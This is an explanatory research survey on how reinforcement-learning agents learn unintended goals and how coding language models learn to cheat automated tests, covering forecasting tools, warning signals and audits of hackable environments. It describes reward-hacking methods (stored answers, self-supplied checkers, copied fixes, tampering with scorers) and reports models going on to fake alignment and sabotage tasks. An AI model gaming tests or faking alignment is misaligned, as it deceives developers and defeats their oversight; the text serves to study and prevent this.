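If several goals fit the training levels, designers can try to estimate which one an agent will learn. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 298 agents to find objects in mazes, some of them first for one object and then for another. They then let each agent choose between two objects at a time. With only one score per object, they correctly predicted for about 90 percent of held-out pairs which object an agent chose more often.

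Their model assigns each feature, such as a shape or a colour, a strength that determines how much training on one object raises the value of others with that feature. Suppose shape has a strength of 3 and colour a strength of 1, and training on a red cross raises its value from 0 to 4. If the features don't affect each other, a black cross then has a value of 3 and a red ring a value of 1. The model's probability of choosing an object is proportional to e raised to the power of that object's value, so the agent would choose the black cross about seven times as often as the red ring.

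Brown and Young found that shape tended to matter more than colour, whereas Langosco and colleagues' agent favoured colour, choosing the yellow gem over the red line. Both studies used PPO to train networks on images of mazes. Designers therefore can't assume that a bias measured in one maze will hold in another.

Goals from the first stage of training also persisted through the second. When Brown and Young fitted their model only to agents with one stage of training, it still predicted the choices of agents with two stages better than the alternatives they tried. But all the agents had the same network design and algorithm, and Brown and Young ran each training sequence only once.

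### Goals missing from the list

A list of possible wrong goals is never complete. Langosco and colleagues could distinguish "move right" from "go to the end wall" because they had thought of both, but the agent might have learned a goal that nobody had listed. Passing the check therefore doesn't prove that an agent will learn the intended goal.

The check can cover more than the listed goals, though. If designers place the coin independently of everything else in the level, an agent pursuing any goal that ignores the coin will miss reward in some levels, even if the designers never considered that goal. But this placement doesn't separate the coin from its features. If the coin is the only round yellow object in training, an agent may learn to collect anything round or anything yellow. Regret-based training doesn't need the list, but it can't help here either unless some level contains another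 round or yellow object.

Designers can check whether a wrong goal would earn the same reward as the intended one on every step that can occur in training. Finding such a goal is more conclusive than finding none, because it shows that the reward cannot distinguish the two goals, however long the agent trains. Success in the training levels is then no evidence of which goal the agent has learned.

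### What researchers predicted about learned goals

Langosco and colleagues had reason to expect misgeneralisation, because they built their test levels to separate goals that could not be told apart in the training levels. Others had proposed the maze with cheese in the corner and the keys and chests before these experiments. But the researchers used each agent's behaviour to infer which goal it had learned, and they were somewhat surprised that the maze agent kept relying on the corner after the cheese no longer always appeared there.

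Abdel Sadek and colleagues' theorems predict that regret-based training will be more robust than ordinary training when distinguishing levels are rare. Their experiments mostly confirmed this, and also found thresholds of 1 and 10 percent that the theorems had not predicted. Brown and Young's model comes closest to predicting the learned goal itself, because it can work from only a description of an agent's training once it has data from many similar agents.

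Designers could have seen from CoinRun's level generator that "get the coin" and "run right" would earn the same reward during training. They could therefore have predicted that training would not separate the two goals, but they could not have predicted from the generator that the agent would run right.

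## Language models trained on coding tasks

CoinRun's designers could have listed a handful of goals that would earn the same reward as getting the coin. Language models that learn to write programs are usually rewarded for passing automatic tests, and there are far more ways to pass them without doing the task. Dharna and colleagues argue that training on internet-scale data has not removed the failures of older agents and can make them worse. Deng and colleagues have tried to predict, before a training run on coding tasks begins, when such a failure will become dominant.

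### How tests reward a program

In a typical training task, the model receives a problem description, such as a bug report, and writes several attempted solutions. Software runs tests on each attempt and computes a reward from the results. For longer tasks, the model works in a sandbox, an isolated copy of a software project where it can read files and run commands.

Many developers use a learning algorithm called GRPO, which compares each attempt with the others at the same task:

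advantage = (reward − group's mean reward) / group's standard deviation

Training then makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely. If a share p of the attempts pass, each passing attempt has an advantage of √((1 − p) / p). With 16 attempts, a single success has an advantage of 3.87, while eight successes have an advantage of 1 each. The algorithm therefore reinforces each success most strongly when successes are rare, whether the attempt solved the problem or only satisfied the tests.

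The reward is intended for code that does what the description asks on every input, but tests cover only some inputs. Suppose a task has ten tests and gives a reward of 1 for passing all of them. A program with one small bug passes nine and gets 0, while a program that contains only the ten expected answers gets 1. This is a value inversion, because on all other inputs the first program is nearly always right and the second nearly always wrong. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi's account of how it trained a model, reports that tests can also reject valid solutions or give different results when run again.

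Cheating here means passing the tests without doing the task. A model can exploit a flawed reward by storing the expected answers, exploit a loosely constrained environment by copying a solution it can access, or interfere with the program that checks its work. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports copying in early training runs, where models recovered finished fixes from a project's version history or from spare copies of its code.

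### Why the starting rate doesn't settle the onset

Deng and colleagues built two training environments from programming puzzles and left a known loophole in each. In the first, with 992 puzzles, the model can supply its own checking program. In the second, with 950, it sees a few example tests and can store their answers. An attempt receives a reward of 0.5 if it compiles, plus 3 if it passes either the full tests or the weaker check. Software labels each attempt as correct, cheating or other. In the second environment, an attempt counts as cheating only if it passes every visible example and none of the remaining tests, so a partly correct program counts as "other".

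The onset, the first step at which at least half of the attempts cheat, depends on how fast cheating grows as well as on how common it is at the outset. Take the odds of cheating, meaning the probability of cheating divided by the probability of not cheating, and suppose they grow by a fixed percentage at each step:

| Starting odds | Growth per step | Steps to even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10% | 73 |
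| 0.01 | 10% | 49 |
| 0.001 | 3% | 234 |
| 0.01 | 3% | 156 |

A model whose odds start at 0.001 and grow by 10 percent reaches even odds in less than half the time taken by a model whose odds start at 0.01 and grow by 3 percent.

Growth in cheating can't begin until the model cheats in at least one attempt, which is partly a matter of luck. In the standard setting, each training step covers 16 puzzles with 16 attempts at each. If the model cheats in one attempt in 1,000, a step has a 23 percent chance of including at least one cheat. With 64 attempts at each puzzle, the chance is 64 percent. This fits the finding that more attempts per puzzle can make the growth start earlier, and it helps explain why runs of the same recipe differ.

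### Simulating the course of training

SimHack, the program that makes the forecasts, doesn't simulate the neural network. For each puzzle, it stores the probabilities that an attempt will be correct, cheating or something else. At each simulated step, it takes the puzzles that the recipe schedules, draws the outcomes of the attempts at random from these probabilities, and updates the probabilities for every puzzle:

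next probabilities ∝ α × present probabilities + β

Here α strengthens or weakens existing tendencies and β adds new ones. Both depend on the outcomes just sampled, each weighted by its advantage. A cheat on one puzzle can therefore make cheating more likely on puzzles outside the batch.

SimHack updates the logarithms of the odds. Suppose an attempt at a puzzle has a probability of 0.20 of being correct, 0.01 of cheating and 0.79 of being something else. If an update adds 0.1 to the logarithm for cheating, the ratio of cheating to "something else" rises by about 10.5 percent (a factor of e^0.1). The three probabilities are then rescaled to sum to 1, which gives cheating a probability of 0.011. The program also smooths its updates over several steps and scales them by the recipe's learning rate.

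A full table of how correct and cheating attempts at each of 992 puzzles affect those at every other puzzle would need nearly 4 million numbers. SimHack instead gives each combination of puzzle and behaviour two short lists of numbers, one for how strongly it influences other combinations and one for how strongly it responds to them. The product of one combination's influence list and another's response list gives the effect of the first on the second.

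Deng and colleagues fit these numbers to a few complete training runs. They choose the values for which the behaviour that followed each step best matches the probabilities simulated from the attempts at that step. For a new recipe, SimHack starts from the model's behaviour before training and simulates the run many times, which gives a distribution of onsets.

### How good the forecasts were

The researchers collected 325 runs over 33 settings that differed in the order of the puzzles, the number of attempts, the learning rate and the size of the model (Qwen3 with 0.6 billion or 4 billion parameters). The runs contain more than 19.3 million attempts and took about 9,000 hours on graphics processors.

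For the main test, Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to ten runs of the smaller model, all with the same random order of puzzles. They then forecast the results of eight recipes for the larger model and checked the forecasts against real runs. For comparison, they also used five real runs of each recipe to predict five others.

| Measure | SimHack | Five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the median onset | 11.3% | 23.5% |
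| Correlation between predicted and actual order of recipes | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Loss for a cautious (20th percentile) estimate | 7.9% | 8.3% |

SimHack can predict onset better than real runs of the same recipe because onsets vary so much that the median of five runs is a noisy estimate, while SimHack can simulate each recipe 100 times. Its advantage almost disappears for the cautious estimate, which matters most to someone deciding how long they can safely train. On that measure, SimHack did worse than the real runs for three of the eight recipes.

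Both methods had an error of exactly zero for the recipe with a low learning rate, probably because no run reached the onset. Deng and colleagues assign such runs the last step of training. Forecasting that a recipe won't reach the onset is useful, but this case lowers both averages. Without it, the average errors are 12.9 and 26.9 percent.

The ten small runs took about 133 processor-hours, less than three runs of the larger model take. The forecasts also need the starting probabilities, which the researchers estimated by sampling 1,024 attempts at each puzzle. That made about a million attempts in all, roughly as many as twenty training runs of the larger model produce. These attempts involve no training and can be reused for every recipe that starts from the same model, so the method saves the most computation when developers want to compare many recipes.

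Deng and colleagues used SimHack in this way to choose the order of the puzzles. They simulated a set of possible orders, picked four promising hand-designed ones, and trained real models on them. On average, these models trained 96.6 percent longer before cheating took over than models given the puzzles in four ordinary orders, such as random or easiest first. They also solved slightly more puzzles honestly before that point, but the loophole remained.

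Cheating started earlier when easy puzzles came first, a common choice, than under many of the alternatives. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard puzzles until later, when few honest attempts succeed and compete with cheating. The advantage formula shows how this could work. A cheating attempt that is the only one of 16 to pass has an advantage of 3.87, which falls to 0.88 if eight honest attempts also pass.

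SimHack can also rank puzzles by how strongly cheating on them spreads to other puzzles. The three with the strongest effect all produced shortcuts or stored answers. In the environment with visible examples, stored answers were at first much rarer than ordinary mistakes that happened to pass the examples, but they came to dominate training. Removing the failures that were most frequent at first would therefore have missed the stored answers.

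### Limits of the forecasts

SimHack has no category for cheating that doesn't use one of the two known loopholes, so it would probably count any new method as "other". If a model learned to hide its cheating from the labelling software, the records used for fitting would also be inaccurate.

The forecasts covered new recipes, but every recipe drew on the same pool of puzzles. SimHack learns separate numbers for each puzzle, so it can't forecast the effect of puzzles that were missing from the earlier runs. Both models are also small, and the larger has only about seven times as many parameters. The method worked despite the difference in size because the smaller model already cheated. If a loophole were too hard for small models to exploit, there would be no cheating to learn from. Similarly, the behaviour of Pan and colleagues' small traffic networks didn't indicate that larger ones would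 stop their cars.

### Warning signs during training

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, looked for signs of cheating in the model itself. They trained models on programming problems using an incomplete set of tests with three known loopholes, and kept a complete set for measurement. They counted an attempt as a cheat if it passed at least 80 percent of the incomplete set but less than 10 percent of the complete set.

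At intervals during training, the model answered three questions about each solution in a fixed set of cheating solutions: whether it was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and what would make the tests accept a wrong answer. Two other language models graded the replies from 0 to 5. The warning score is the share of solutions for which all three replies got at least 4.

In the main experiment, which used a model with 14 billion parameters, the score passed 0.35 at about step 124, and sustained cheating began at about step 164. Beigi and colleagues define sustained cheating as a rate of at least 25 percent at two consecutive checks. The score also helped predict later cheating, even when the current rate was known. Models that cheated in less than 5 percent of attempts but had a high score were cheating in 37 percent of attempts 20 steps later, compared with 25 percent for models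 that had cheated in 15 to 30 percent of attempts but had a low score.

Beigi and colleagues call their threshold of 0.35 descriptive and report that nearby thresholds give the same order of events. They also found signals in the network's internal activity that appeared slightly earlier than the corresponding replies. Removing these signals lowered the rate of cheating by 26 percentage points and hardly affected coding accuracy when no test was involved. But the researchers identified the signals from the model at step 200, after sustained cheating had begun, so developers could use them as a warning only if they had already found them in an earlier run.

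Beigi and colleagues' warning method requires a run that is already under way, while SimHack needs only earlier runs of other recipes. However, the warning method monitors the model that developers are training, and it can detect a change that doesn't show in the rate of cheating. When the researchers switched a cheating model to the complete tests, its rate of cheating fell from 40 to 6 percent within 20 steps and later to 3 percent, but its warning score barely moved. After 80 steps, they switched it back, and sustained cheating returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

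Blocking two of the three loopholes moved the cheating to the third, which then accounted for 85 to 91 percent of it. Fixing only the loophole a model currently uses may therefore achieve little.

### Searching for loopholes before training

Developers can also have another language model attack the tests before training starts. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) did this for 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real software bugs. The attacking model wrote code changes meant to pass the tests without fixing the bug. Rajan then ran each passing change and the reference fix on the same 6 to 12 further inputs, and counted a task as hackable if the two behaved differently.

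The first audit reported 22.4 percent of tasks as hackable. Without the comparison, it would have reported 28.6 percent, because on three tasks the only "cheats" that passed were the correct fix. The result also depends on which model attempts the hacks. A newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, found an average of 57.8 percent of the 49 tasks hackable over three runs, and 35 of them in at least one run. When Rajan stopped showing it part of the reference fix, which a model in training wouldn't see, the average fell to 32.0 percent.

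*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) audited a much larger set of tasks in which a model uses a command line. Three models tried to cheat without seeing the program that checked their work. A language model judged the results, and people reviewed its judgments.

| Auditor | Tasks | Attacker | Share with a loophole |
|---|---|---|---|
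| Rajan | 49 from SWE-bench Verified | Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% |
| Rajan | The same 49 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% |
| Zeng and colleagues | 1,860 from five collections | Three models | 22% |
| Zeng and colleagues | 89 from Terminal Bench 2.0 | Three models | 53% |
| Rajan | 100 from SWE-bench Pro V2 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 23% |
| Rajan | 112 from DeepSWE | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 8% |

These figures aren't directly comparable, since the two audits define a loophole differently and give the attackers different help. A change that behaves differently from the reference fix may also be a valid alternative. When Rajan counted only differences on inputs that the bug report describes, the first two rates fell to 8.2 and 21.8 percent. Still, engineers had spent 404 hours repairing SWE-bench Pro V2 before Rajan attacked it, so a rate of 23 percent suggests that careful human repair leaves many loopholes.

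Models don't necessarily use a loophole in a task, so Rajan also examined 873 recorded solutions that had passed their tests and that others had used to train a coding model. Of these, 19.4 percent gave a different answer from the reference fix on a case in the problem description, and a language model judged 6.9 percent of the 873 to be wrong. One of the wrong solutions recognised the random numbers in the tests and returned stored answers. No person labelled these cases, and two further reviews by models agreed only in part.

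Attempts to repair hackable tasks can also fail. A language model wrote new tests to block the cheats, but 61.9 percent of the tests with a clear result rejected the reference fix. Another language model judged that the new tests had repaired seven of eight hackable tasks, but when Rajan ran them, he found that they had repaired one.

Zeng and colleagues automated repair as a loop. One model looks for a way to cheat, another changes the checking program, and the software accepts the change only if known honest solutions still pass and a fresh attempt can still solve the task. Before the loop starts, the software moves the checking to a separate sandbox that the model can't reach. The researchers tested the result on 102 tasks with Claude Opus 5, a stronger model than the ones that did the repairs:

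| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Honest attempts that passed | 93.1% | 91.2% |
| Attacks that succeeded | 69.9% | 12.1% |
| Attacks that succeeded when the attacker could read the checking program | 99.3% | 63.1% |

The last row gives a better idea of what a model might discover during a long training run, although a model in training normally has to infer from its rewards how the checking works.

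Xiaomi's developers used a similar search before a large training run. Their attacking model found many ways to cheat that the developers had not seen in training, and they repeated the search and repairs until it found none. Confirmed cheats still occurred during the run, but always in less than 2 percent of attempts. Xiaomi also gave these attempts zero reward, so the low rate doesn't show how well the search worked on its own. Unlike the approval-based remedies in REALab, such a penalty still lets a model earn reward by cheating in ways that the detector misses. Deng and colleagues cite this risk as a reason to forecast cheating instead of only punishing it.

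### Cheating that spreads to other behaviour

Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in 2025 that models that learn to cheat on tests can also start to misbehave in other ways. Beigi and colleagues summarise their paper, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, and similar studies as finding that models trained on coding tasks with loopholes went on to fake agreement with their training goals and to sabotage unrelated tasks. Deng and colleagues cite a second Anthropic study, from August 2026, as evidence that cheating in training may lead to harmful actions once a model is in use.

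Beigi and colleagues also asked their models questions unrelated to coding. Across checkpoints, the warning score explained 77 percent of the variation in how often the answers were harmful or otherwise misaligned, and the score rose about 45 steps before the rate of such answers did. Both quantities increase during training, so the correlation doesn't show that one causes the other.

METR and Redwood Research found that agents in the July 2026 Hugging Face incident developed a universal cheat for a cybersecurity benchmark within four hours, then spent days trying to make the benchmark's scorer accept cheats (summarised in Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

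### Predictions about cheating on tests

Deng and colleagues predicted when cheating would take over, but not its form. The test of puzzle orders is an especially clear example of prediction, because the researchers used simulations to choose the four orders before training the models. They explained the effect of easy puzzles only after seeing the results.

Beigi and colleagues' score predicts cheating before it becomes frequent, but only after training has begun. Xiaomi's search identified particular ways to cheat before the main run, and the developers blocked them, so the run couldn't show whether the model would have found them. *Maco-RL* reports loopholes that its developers discovered from models that had already used them.

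An audit can identify a loophole, and a simulator like SimHack can then estimate when a given training recipe will lead a model to exploit it. Combining the two would still require a detector for that loophole and earlier runs in which models exploited it.
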